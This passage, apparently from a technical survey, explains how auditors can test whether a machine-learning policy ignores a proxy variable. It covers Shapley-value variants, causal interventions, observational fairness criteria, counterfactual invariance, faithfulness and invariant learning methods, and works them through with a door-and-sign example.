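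Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version with a similar example, in which two binary inputs always match. An input that the function does not depend on should receive no credit. Shapley values are supposed to guarantee this, but Janzing and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to the game v, not to the function f. Under conditional filling, learning X₂ changes the guess, so X₂ contributes to the game even though f does not depend on it. The widely used software package SHAP was presented as computing the conditional version, but it approximated that with the interventional one because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the stated theory mistaken, and they warn against "improving" the software by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

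Aas and colleagues had done this in 2019, using several statistical methods to draw missing inputs that fit the known ones. Frye and colleagues pursued the same aim with a neural network. Both wanted to avoid the problem described in the previous section, that interventional filling runs the model on inputs that may never occur. This does no harm in the example, since f = X₁ gives sensible outputs everywhere, but with the policies A = X₁ + c(X₃ − X₁X₂) the credits would depend on c.

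Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version of the Shapley value suits a different purpose. In their first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each version and set up to ten of them to the population average in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than following the other. But the test favors the interventional version, because it scores the rankings by editing inputs, and that version measures the effect of such edits. A real applicant would have to change facts, such as the number of bank accounts she holds, and other inputs might then change as well.

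Their second experiment is about the data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes because it gives some credit to genes that the regression dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would want that, since she has no interest in the particular regression.

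Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional values can help detect a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute removed from its inputs. In a model of five-year mortality that excluded body mass index, conditional values still gave the index credit because it correlated with inputs such as waist measurement. But the credit only indicates a correlation. Suppose that X₂ is race. It receives 0.4 whether X₁ is a postcode that the lender uses to sort applicants by race or a qualification that the job requires.

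Kumar and colleagues find problems with both versions. Interventional credits rely on impossible inputs, and conditional credits depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose we add a third input to the example, X₃, which is an exact copy of X₂ and which the model also ignores. The model and its predictions are unchanged. But X₂ now changes the guess only when it comes first of the three, so its credit falls from 0.4 to 0.8/3, or about 0.27. X₃ gets the same credit, so together they get about 0.53. Two auditors of the same model could therefore report different credits for a sensitive attribute if only one of them also listed a column that duplicates it. Conditional credits are also hard to compute, because with d inputs they require up to 2ᵈ different distributions.

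The dispute has since shifted towards whether analysts disclose which version they used. In a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and conclude that a Shapley value means little unless the analyst reports which version it is. For models of tabular data, they suggest using the interventional version by default and also discussing the conditional one when two columns are related by construction.

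### Which answer fits "this policy ignores P"

If P is the recorded input, the interventional answer is correct. The model f = X₁ ignores X₂, and only the interventional version gives X₂ zero credit in every case. The conditional version would also treat the target-seeker in the door example as depending on the sign. For someone who knows only that the sign points right, the chance that the seeker goes right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conditional version gives the sign a credit of 0.2 for a choice it did not influence.

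However, a zero for one case proves little. If an applicant's X₁ is 0, which is the average, X₁ gets an interventional credit of zero even though the model uses only X₁. To support the claim, the auditor needs zeros across all cases that could arise. A more direct check is to edit P in many files and look for any change in the output.

Neither version settles a claim about the fact behind P. A correlation of 0.8 between X₁ and X₂ can arise because the fact behind X₂ causes the fact behind X₁, because the causation runs the other way, or because something else causes both. In the first case, with X₁ := 0.8X₂ + noise, raising the fact behind X₂ by one unit raises the output by 0.8. In the other two, raising it doesn't change the output. The two versions give Shapley values of 0.4 and 0 in all three cases, because both use only the model and the joint distribution of its inputs. So a company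 that tells applicants "your postcode is not an input to our model" needs causal evidence about the world before it can also promise that "moving house will not affect your application".

### When there are several ways to change P

So far P has been a cell in a table, which an editor can overwrite. But an editor cannot change the length of an answer without changing its words. The editor can lengthen it by repeating sentences, adding polite filler or adding relevant facts. Suppose a scoring program counts only correct facts. Repeating sentences leaves the score unchanged, while adding correct facts raises it, even when both edits produce the same number of words. The score therefore appears to depend on length under the second edit but not under the first.

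The same ambiguity affects facts in the world. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, analyse an example about total cholesterol, which is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. In their invented model the two types vary independently, and the level of heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise, all in standardised units. In ordinary data, an extra unit of total cholesterol goes with 0.5 more heart disease on average. But raising total cholesterol by one unit has no single effect:

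- through LDL alone, heart disease rises by 2;
- through HDL alone, it falls by 1;
- through half a unit of each, it rises by 0.5.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a natural definition of an intervention on P is circular. Under this definition, an action is an intervention if it sets P to the chosen value, doesn't change how any other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies. An action meets these conditions exactly when the outcome matches the causal model's prediction, so no experiment could refute a model that fits the ordinary data. Someone who believes that total cholesterol raises heart disease by 0.5 per unit can dismiss the experiment with LDL by saying that it also changed how heart disease depends on total cholesterol.

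Developers can raise the same objection to an audit. Suppose a developer claims that a score ignores length, but an auditor lengthens some answers and their scores rise. The developer replies that the auditor's edits must have changed the quality too, so they were not interventions on length. This is sometimes a fair complaint, but if a change in the score is itself enough to disqualify an edit, no edit can count as evidence against the claim.

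Jørgensen and colleagues go on to show that the circularity is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for a rule that decides which actions count as which interventions:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
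4. An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count.

Only the circular rule satisfies all four requirements, so a useful rule has to break at least one. One proposed rule drops the first requirement and accepts the LDL experiment as a way of raising total cholesterol. Under that rule, the rise of 2, where the model predicted 0.5, refutes the model. The rule is so strict that even sensible models of summary quantities like total cholesterol may fail when many different actions are possible.

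Another of their rules accepts only the simplest action that brings about the change. In their example, a sedentary man wonders how smoking one pack of cigarettes in a week would affect his heart. A study whose participants also took up rigorous exercise would not answer his question. But the participants can't hold everything else fixed, since smokers take smoking breaks and carry lighters. Smoking without the exercise programme seems to count because it is the simpler change.

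Which action is simplest can depend on how simplicity is measured, though. In another example, an agent can walk to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions give a reward of +1, and the nearest one gives −1. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific action, the agent picks among the three left-hand positions at random and gets +1 two times out of three. If it is the shortest walk, the agent always gets −1.

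An auditor has to choose which edits to test, because if no edit that changes an answer's length ever changes its score, the policy must give every answer the same score. Any two answers of different lengths have the same score, since one can be edited into the other. Two answers of equal length also have the same score, since both match a third answer of a different length. "Ignores length" is therefore meaningful only for a chosen set of edits, such as those that add repetition or filler but no new facts. The auditor and the developer should agree on that set before either sees the scores.

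## What correlation and independence can show about invariance

Many auditors have only records of past cases, which show what the proxy was, what the policy did and perhaps what happened afterwards. They cannot edit the policy's inputs or change the facts behind them. A condition they can check from such records is an observational criterion, which Kilbertus and colleagues define as one that depends only on the joint distribution of the recorded variables. It therefore gives the same result for any two systems that produce the same records.

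### Zero correlation, independence and conditional independence

The weakest criterion in common use is zero linear correlation between A and P, which rules out only a straight-line trend. Let P be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let A = P². The mean of P is zero, so the covariance is

E[PA] − E[P]E[A] = E[P³] = 0,

because the cubes of 1 and −1 cancel. Yet P completely determines A. The same cancellation occurs for any P whose distribution is symmetric about zero. An insurer that charges the youngest and the oldest drivers more than everyone else could therefore have premiums that are uncorrelated with age.

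Full independence, written A ⊥ P, requires each action to be equally common at every value of P:

Pr(A = a | P = p) = Pr(A = a) for all a and p.

Independence implies zero correlation, but zero correlation does not imply independence. For example, A = P² can be uncorrelated with P even though P determines A. The two conditions are equivalent when A and P each take only two values.

Auditors can also test for independence given a third variable, usually the legitimate variable G or the true outcome Y. For example, they can group the records by G and check whether A and P are independent within each group, written A ⊥ P | G. In the door example, the target-seeker passes this test and the sign-follower fails it.

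Testing for conditional independence requires more detailed records than testing for independence, and neither property implies the other. The seeker passes the conditional test even though its choices are correlated with the sign overall. Conversely, if a policy outputs P xor G, where G is a separate fair coin, its output is independent of P overall but not among runs with the same G. In work on fairness, where a sensitive attribute S takes the place of P, researchers call A ⊥ S demographic parity and A ⊥ S | Y equalized odds.

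### Two lenders with the same records

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved that no test of this kind can separate certain fair-looking policies from unfair-looking ones. They constructed two causal models that produce identical records. Written for a lender, with N as standard normal noise and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the first model is:

- S := 1 or −1, by a fair coin
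- Y := 1 (repays) with probability σ(2S), otherwise −1
- X₂ := Y + N, the applicant's financial history
- X₁ := X₂ + S
- A := X₁, the score

The second model is:

- S := 1 or −1, by a fair coin
- X₁ := S + 1 + N with probability σ(2S), otherwise S − 1 + N, the applicant's income
- Y := 1 with probability σ(2X₁), otherwise −1
- X₂ := X₁ − S
- A := X₁, the score

In the first model, the score is the applicant's financial history plus S, so two applicants with the same history but different values of S get scores 2 points apart. In the second model, the score is the applicant's income, and the lender doesn't need to know S.

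The two models produce records with the same distribution. S is a fair coin in both. In the first model, the score is S + Y + N, so given S it is normally distributed around S + 1 with probability σ(2S) and around S − 1 otherwise. The second model generates income in the same way. In the first model, S alone gives log-odds of repayment of 2S, and the history adds 2X₂, for a total of 2(S + X₂) = 2A. The chance of repayment given S and the score is therefore σ(2A), as it is in the second model. The features don't distinguish the models either, because in both X₁ equals A and X₂ equals A − S.

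The score in both models is the best available predictor of repayment. The best predictor that also satisfies equalized odds is X₂, again in both models, but it means something different in each:

| Score | In the first model | In the second model | Independent of S given Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = X₁ | history plus S | income alone | no, in both |
| A = X₂ | history alone | income minus S | yes, in both |

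In the second model, a lender that looks only at income fails the test for equalized odds, while one that adjusts income by group passes. There may be good reasons for such an adjustment, but the lender has to use S to make it.

Hardt and colleagues relied on readers' intuition that the two situations differ. Kilbertus and colleagues formalized the difference by asking whether S influences the score along an objectionable path, meaning one that avoids the variables the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds. If the auditor accepts X₁, the score A = X₁ has no objectionable path in the second model but has one in the first. Their theorem states that no observational criterion can in general determine whether such a path exists, either for the best unconstrained predictor or for the best one that satisfies equalized odds.

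An auditor who has only data can't get around this result by collecting more records or computing a better statistic. She needs to know where the columns came from, for example whether X₁ is income from a payslip or a number calculated using S. In this example, the records do show the total effect of S, though not the path it takes. Nothing causes S in either model, so setting S has the same result as conditioning on it, and the average score is 1.76 when S = 1 and −1.76 when S = −1. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither passing nor failing such a test proves anything about fairness, but that a failure should prompt further investigation.

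### The independence that an invariant policy must show

Records can sometimes refute invariance, but they can't prove it. A policy is counterfactually invariant if it would take the same action in each case whatever P had been. Such a policy can use only the part of the input that P does not influence. If that part is independent of P, so are the policy's actions. Veitch and colleagues use this to derive a condition that every invariant policy must meet. The condition depends on how the data arose.

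In some data, the label causes the inputs. For example, a film critic decides on a star rating, Y, and then writes a review to explain it. A program predicts the rating from the text, and P is the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, so genre and rating are associated. Even the words that genre does not influence will then be associated with genre through the rating. This association disappears among reviews with the same rating, so an invariant policy must satisfy A ⊥ P | Y.

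In the other kind, the inputs cause the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, and a program predicts the votes from the text. P is the review's sentiment. If people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews vote more generously, then product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. The part of the text that sentiment does not influence is linked to sentiment only in that both are associated with the votes. That does not make them correlated with each other, so an invariant policy must satisfy A ⊥ P.

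Selection changes which independence condition applies. Suppose there is no common cause, but the data include a review only if its sentiment and votes meet some criterion. Filtering on both creates a correlation between sentiment and whatever influenced the votes. Comparing reviews with the same votes removes that correlation, so the condition is again A ⊥ P | Y. This holds only if the association between P and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that once P and the part of the text it does not influence are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y.

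| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant policy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | A ⊥ P given Y |
| The inputs cause the label; P and Y may share a cause; no selection | A ⊥ P |
| The inputs cause the label; selection on P and Y but no shared cause; purely spurious association | A ⊥ P given Y |

A useful policy can rarely satisfy both A ⊥ P and A ⊥ P | Y, so it matters which one the auditor checks. Suppose that Y has two values and is associated with P, and that A ⊥ P | Y. Then the action rate at P = p is an average of the rates for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is at that value of P. The weights vary with p, so the average can stay constant only if the policy acts equally often for both labels, in which case its actions carry no information about Y.

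### Adjustment sets, and common causes of P and X

Fawkes and Evans derive conditions like these from a single rule. They call a set of variables W a valid adjustment set for P and A if

Pr(A = a | do(P = p)) = Σ Pr(A = a | P = p, W = w) Pr(W = w),

where the sum is over all values w. That is, an analyst can find out what would happen if somebody set P by comparing cases with the same W and then averaging over W as it occurs in the population. On the causal graph, W must block every non-causal route between P and A. It must also leave out anything on a causal route from P to A, and anything that a variable on such a route influences.

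If A is counterfactually invariant to P, then A ⊥ P | W for every valid adjustment set W. This is because, among cases with the same W, any difference in actions across values of P would be an effect of P, and P has no effect on an invariant policy's actions. In the door example, G is a valid adjustment set, so if the seeker is invariant to the sign, the seeker's choice must be independent of it given G. The empty set is not valid there because G links the sign to the seeker's choice. For the film reviews, Y is a valid set. For the helpfulness votes without selection, the empty set is valid, so plain independence is the right test.

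In the earlier college example, practice (P) and exam scores (X) have a common cause, diligence, which raises both. The policy A = X − 0.5P is therefore correlated with practice even though it is invariant to it. Diligence is a valid adjustment set, so the policy's ranking is independent of practice among equally diligent applicants, as the rule requires. But an auditor can't test this, because nobody observes diligence. An auditor who tested for plain independence instead would reject the policy even though it is invariant.

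Veitch and colleagues' theorem assumes that P and the part of X it does not influence have no common cause of their own, and they list this assumption as its main limitation. When there is such a cause, enforcing the theorem's independence discards more information than invariance requires. Such causes are common in text. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes an artificial language in which reviews name a food and then praise or criticise it. If the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, 80% of the pizza reviews might be positive and 80% of the sushi reviews negative. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence would not change its sentiment, so a program that labels every sentence correctly is invariant to the food, even though its labels are strongly correlated with the food.

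Selection can cause the same trouble even when P has no causes at all. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) considers birth sex in data on law students. In the general population, birth sex is close to random, so the women show roughly what the men would have been like if born female, a property called ignorability. This may not hold among law school applicants, because some of the men might not have applied if they had been born female. Suppose that talent has the same distribution in both sexes, but men apply if they are in the top half in talent and women only if they are in the top tenth. A policy that scores talent alone is invariant to sex, yet among applicants the women score higher on average.

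The causal models most common in fairness research assume independent noise and no causes of the sensitive attribute. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such models can represent the true counterfactuals in selected data only if ignorability still holds after selection. An analyst who fits such a model to the applicants would treat the average male applicant as the counterpart of the average female applicant, and would miss the obstacles that the women had overcome.

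### From independence back to invariance

Suppose the auditor has a valid adjustment set and finds the independence that invariance requires. She still can't conclude that the policy is invariant. Fawkes and Evans show this with an example in which A and P each take the values 0 and 1, P may influence A, and the two share no cause. Every case must then be one of four types:

- the policy acts (A = 1) whatever P is;
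- it never acts;
- it acts only if P = 1;
- it acts only if P = 0.

The records show how often the policy acts at each value of P. If A and P are independent, the two rates are equal, so the last two types must be equally common. Suppose both rates are 50%. If f is the share of cases of the third type, the fourth type also has share f, and the first two have 0.5 − f each. The proxy makes no difference in a share 1 − 2f of cases, and f can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

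| Always acts | Never acts | Acts only if P = 1 | Acts only if P = 0 | P makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three rows produce the same records, so the share of cases in which P makes no difference can be anywhere from 0 to 1, however much data we collect. The range is narrower when the policy acts less often. If it acts in only 10% of cases, f can be at most 0.1, so P makes no difference in at least 80% of all cases. Even then, at f = 0.1, everyone the policy acts on would have been spared under the other value of P.

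An experiment that sets P would not distinguish the rows either, because it also measures only frequencies. The independence is good evidence about those frequencies. Fawkes and Evans prove that, given a valid adjustment set W, A ⊥ P | W holds exactly when setting P would not change how often each action occurs among cases with the same W. So independence is enough if the auditor cares only about group rates and knows that W is valid, but she cannot establish that W is valid from the records alone.

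Eisenstein's artificial language also contains an example of independence without invariance. Suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "was delicious" and the other half say it "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "was disappointing" and the other half say it "wasn't delicious". The words "delicious" and "wasn't" are then each equally common in positive and negative reviews, but changing either one reverses the meaning of the sentence. Eisenstein points out that real text is almost never balanced like this, so a correct program's labels will correlate with most words that matter and with many that don't.

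Fawkes and Evans also show that, among models with finitely many values that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. If such a model were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that it would be invariant is zero. In the four-type example, f can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the model is invariant only when f = 0. But people don't choose policies at random, and a policy whose inputs have nothing to do with P has f = 0 by construction. The result is a reason not to infer invariance from independence alone, but it doesn't make invariance unlikely when the auditor knows how the policy was constructed.

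A similar argument underlies their earlier finding that, in almost all discrete models, an invariant function of the other variables uses none that P influences. A given function is invariant exactly when the model's probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation, and a polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. If the function uses an input that P influences, one can always construct a model in which changing P flips both that input and the output, so the polynomial is zero almost nowhere. Exceptions are fragile. For example, the earlier policy that looks only at whether a number is even would no longer be invariant if P occasionally added 1 to the number, instead of 0 or 2.

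### Faithfulness, and systems that break it by design

Researchers who infer causes from records usually rely on an assumption called faithfulness to infer invariance from independence. Under this assumption, every independence in the data, including every conditional one, follows from the structure of the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. An auditor who found that A and P were independent could then conclude that there was no causal path from P to A.

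The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. In an example from *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023), a treatment raises an outcome by 2 per unit, while an unobserved cause that moves one-for-one with the treatment lowers it by 2, and the data show no association once the analyst accounts for a third variable. If the second number were 1.9, an association would appear. For normally distributed and discrete variables, the set of parameters that cancel exactly has measure zero. But a nonzero association can be too small to detect, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

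As Kilbertus and colleagues point out, exact cancellation is unsurprising in a designed system, and both lenders in the example above violate faithfulness. In the first model, S influences repayment directly, but repayment is independent of S given the score, because the score is the best possible predictor and already contains everything S reveals about repayment. In the second model, X₂ is income minus S, so it depends on S, yet it is independent of S given Y because it is the best score that satisfies equalized odds. If both models were faithful, an auditor could tell them apart by their different patterns of independence.

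Training penalties raise the same problem. If a developer penalizes any association between A and P, training will favor weights that remove it, and one way to remove it is to offset one effect of P with another or with the influence of a common cause. The college policy A = X − P is an example. With normally distributed noise, it is fully independent of practice, although each extra unit of practice lowers an applicant's rank. An auditor who later finds that A and P are independent can tell that the penalty removed the association, but not whether it did so by removing P's effect on A or by offsetting it.

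Control systems violate faithfulness even without a penalty. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller designed to hold a reading at zero while a random disturbance pushes it up and down. The reading is the sum of the disturbance and the controller's output. The controller adjusts its output at a rate proportional to the reading's distance from zero. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the reading, its only input, and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it does not measure.

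The controller cancels the disturbance almost perfectly, so its output is nearly the disturbance with the sign reversed. The small error left in the reading is proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a long period, a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, so the error is uncorrelated with the output. This result doesn't require finely tuned parameters, since any controller that works well will produce something like it. For example, a cruise control reads the car's speed, but in a log of a drive, the throttle would follow the hills and the speed would hardly vary.

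According to Kennaway, a more general measure than linear correlation can reveal the link if the measurements are close together in time. But when they are further apart than the time over which the signal stays correlated with itself, successive values look like unrelated noise and every statistical measure of dependence goes towards zero. An auditor who takes only occasional snapshots of a policy that acts continuously on its surroundings could therefore conclude that the policy ignores its only input.

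### Penalizing dependence in practice

These results rule out a guarantee, but a penalty on dependence might still push ordinary training towards invariance. Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify text. They compared two penalties. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between P = 0 and P = 1, and so encourages A ⊥ P. The conditional penalty measures the same difference separately for each label, and so encourages A ⊥ P | Y.

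In the first experiment, the team created a proxy whose effects they knew exactly. For each Amazon clothing review, they tossed a coin and attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", depending on the result, P. They selected reviews so that P matched the label, a good or bad rating, only 30% of the time. Since P affected only the suffixes, swapping them produced the true counterfactual review. The label causes the text in these data, so under the theorem, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. With that penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of the penalty reduced accuracy considerably.

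The second experiment used real sentiment as the proxy. One program predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, and another predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The team tested both by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In each case, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. For the category tag, where the label causes the text, the marginal penalty was the wrong one and made the program more sensitive to sentiment.

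The matching penalty also helped when the association changed. In training, sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time. As this share rose in the test data, programs trained without a penalty became much less accurate, and at 80% the one that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance. Programs with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, although they were slightly less accurate on data like the training data. A third task was to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples in which annotators had tended to write contradictions with words such as "not". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but the marginal penalty did not. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the program gave every pair of sentences the same label.

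Enforcing the right independence during training can therefore bring a program closer to invariance than the theory guarantees. But Veitch and colleagues knew this only because they tested it by intervention, editing the texts and checking whether the predictions changed. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) skips the training step and measures counterfactual invariance directly in an already trained model.

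### Records from several environments

Records from more than one place or period can distinguish policies that no single set of records can, because something other than the auditor may have changed the proxy. Suppose the logs from the door task show only the sign and the chosen door. The sign is correct 90% of the time, so the target-seeker goes where it points in 90% of runs. A careless sign-follower, which obeys the sign with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the other door, produces the same logs. In a second building, the signs are correct only 60% of the time. The careless follower still goes where the sign points in 90% of runs, but the seeker does so in only 60%. With logs from both buildings, the auditor can tell the two apart without changing any signs, provided that the agent follows the same policy in both buildings.

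Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016, turns this idea into a statistical procedure. It looks for sets of variables that predict a target equally well, and in the same way, in every environment. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) states the method's assumption that environments may differ in how other variables arise but not in how the target arises from its direct causes. In the linear version, the remaining noise in the target must also be independent of those causes. Under these assumptions, the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable it selects is a direct cause.

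An auditor can apply the method to a policy by taking the policy's action as the target. If the method then selects P, that is evidence that the policy uses P. But P may still be a cause even if the method doesn't select it, because the guarantee allows missed causes. Even a procedure that never selected anything would satisfy it. A claim that the policy ignores P therefore needs separate evidence that P is not a cause.

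*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) goes further and proves that, under its assumptions about how the data arise, ordinary records plus two additional environments determine the answers to counterfactual questions about single cases. This result depends heavily on those assumptions. In the four-type example, an environment that changed only how often P = 1 would leave the action rate at 50% for both values of P, so every row of the table would still fit the data.

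Invariant risk minimisation applies the idea to training. It looks for features of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It should therefore exclude features whose relation to the label changes between environments. The exact problem is hard to solve, so most users rely on an approximation called IRMv1, and later tests have been disappointing. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and can overfit by relying on spurious features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews a case study by Dranker and colleagues on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which invariant risk minimisation gained little over ordinary training. Its performance also depended on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was.

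Some of the difficulty lies in the data, not the algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a spurious feature will look invariant if the factor behind it does not vary across the environments. If the signs were correct 90% of the time in every building, the auditor would learn no more about the seeker and the careless follower from the logs of a hundred buildings than from the logs of one. The same work concludes from two large benchmark studies, DomainBed and WILDS, that the coverage of the data, how researchers choose among trained models and how much effort they spend on tuning can matter as much as the method.

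## When the environment forces a correlation on a well-behaved policy

The target-seeker in the door example never uses the sign, yet it goes where the sign points in 90% of runs. Most policies that act on the legitimate variable G show similar correlations, because anything correlated with G in the environment tends to be correlated with their actions too. A rule that forbids such correlations can therefore forbid good behaviour.

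### When the correlation is unavoidable

Suppose a policy acts on G alone, apart from its own randomness, and its actions don't influence P. Among cases with the same G, the proxy then carries no further information about the action, so

Pr(A = a | P = p) = Σ Pr(A = a | G = g) Pr(G = g | P = p),

where the sum is over all values g. The policy determines the first factor and the environment determines the second. If P and G are linked, the second factor changes with p, and the sum usually changes with it.

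When G has only two values, a policy that makes any use of G can't escape the correlation. Say it acts (A = 1) with probability a₁ when G = 1 and a₀ when G = 0. Then

Pr(A = 1 | P = p) = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀) Pr(G = 1 | P = p).

If P and G are linked, this is the same for every p only when a₁ = a₀, meaning the policy ignores G.

There are exceptions when G has more values. The policy may use only a part of G that is unrelated to P. For example, if the target can be on the left or right side of one of two floors, and the sign indicates only the side, an agent that chooses only the floor can be independent of the sign. Effects can also cancel. Suppose the target is on the left, in the middle or on the right, with left and right equally likely, and a lamp lights when it is in the middle. A policy that never opens a gate when the target is on the left, opens it half the time when the target is in the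 middle, and always opens it when the target is on the right will open it half the time whether or not the lamp is lit. But a small change to any one of these rates brings the correlation back.

### Where the link comes from

**P and G share a cause.** A cleaning robot runs when the hall floor is dirty. Rain dirties the floor and fills the umbrella stand, so the robot runs more often when the stand is full. Filling the stand by hand on a dry day wouldn't start the robot, so do(P = p) does not change its action.

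**G causes P.** In the door example, the sign copies the target's location with occasional mistakes. Turning the sign doesn't move the target, so the seeker's choice stays the same.

**The policy's own action causes P.** A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If she brakes for pedestrians, her braking correlates perfectly with the light, but switching the light on by hand would not make her brake. A system that learns from recordings of her driving can mistake the light for the cause of braking. *Causal Machine Learning* describes a model that learns to brake only when the light is on, which gives a low error on the recordings. De Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this causal misidentification and report evidence of it in natural imitation tasks, but they tested their remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones.

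An agent that learns from its own experience can create a similar problem for itself. For example, an agent might see a map at the entrance that shows whether the target is in the left or right room at the far end. It always takes the upper corridor to the left room and the lower corridor to the right room. When it has to choose a room, its corridor already matches the map, so it can forget the map and go by the corridor. If it does, moving it to the other corridor halfway makes it choose the wrong room. An agent that remembered the map would have the same correlation between corridor and room, but moving it would not change which room it chose.

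In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in theory and in experiments. *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that it differs from the confusion in imitation learning because the agent helps create the misleading correlation. An unfamiliar route through the same environment is enough to make the habit fail.

Selecting which runs to keep can also create a correlation. Suppose the sign is broken and points left or right at random, so it matches the target half the time. A technician keeps every recording in which the sign was correct but deletes eight out of nine in which it was wrong. On average, 18 runs leave nine recordings with a correct sign and one with a wrong sign. In the archive, the seeker goes where the sign points 90% of the time, as in the original example. Setting the sign would not change the seeker's choice here either.

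When P causes G, setting P does change the action. If staff move the target to wherever the sign points, turning the sign moves the target, and the seeker follows it. The sign then has a total effect on the seeker's choice but no direct effect.

### The doors and the sign, worked through

To compute the seeker's correlation with the sign, write left as −1 and right as 1. The target and the sign are each equally likely to be on or point to either side, so both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is then the average of the product GP, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't:

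0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The seeker's action equals G, so its correlation with the sign is also 0.8. If the sign is correct with probability q, the correlation is 2q − 1.

Now suppose an auditor requires the agent's choices to be independent of the sign. The agent must go right equally often whichever way the sign points. Call this rate c. When the sign points right, the target is on the right in 90% of runs, so an agent that goes right in a share c of them must miss the target in at least |0.9 − c| of them. When the sign points left, the target is on the right in only 10% of runs, and the agent must miss it in at least |c − 0.1|. The sign points each way half the time, so the overall share of misses is at least

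½(|0.9 − c| + |c − 0.1|).

The two terms in the brackets add up to 0.8 for any c between 0.1 and 0.9, and to more outside that range. The agent therefore misses the target in at least 40% of runs, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.6. With a sign that is correct with probability q, where q is at least one half, the terms add up to at least 2q − 1, and the ceiling is

1 − ½(2q − 1) = 1.5 − q.

The ceiling is 1 for a sign that points at random and falls to 0.5 for one that is always correct.

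*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general result behind this calculation. If a predictor of a yes-or-no outcome is independent of group membership, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Here the groups are runs where the sign points right and runs where it points left, with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.8, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.4 or more.

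One policy that reaches the ceiling has c = 0.5. In 100 typical runs it does the following:

| Target | Sign | Runs | Runs in which the agent reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 45 | 25 |
| left | left | 45 | 25 |
| right | left | 5 | 5 |
| left | right | 5 | 5 |

The agent goes right in 25 of the 50 runs where the sign points right and in 25 of the 50 where it points left, so it passes the auditor's test. But in 40 of the 100 runs, it walks away from a visible target even though the sign is correct.

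Setting the sign by hand shows that the agent's choice depends on it. With the sign set to right, the agent goes right in 5/9 of the runs with the target on the right and in none of the runs with the target on the left, or 28% overall. With the sign set to left, it goes right in 72%. The seeker would have gone right in 50% either way. Other values of c between 0.1 and 0.9 give different policies with an accuracy of 0.6, but in all of them, setting the sign to right instead of left makes the agent 44 percentage points less likely to go right.

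A policy that ignores the sign can't do as well. As the formula for two values of G showed, its choices are uncorrelated with the sign only if it goes right equally often wherever the target is. It then finds the target half the time. Any policy that does better than 0.5 while keeping its choices independent of the sign has to read the sign and sometimes act against the target. The auditor asked for independence to exclude policies that depend on the sign, but the best-performing policy that meets this requirement does depend on it.

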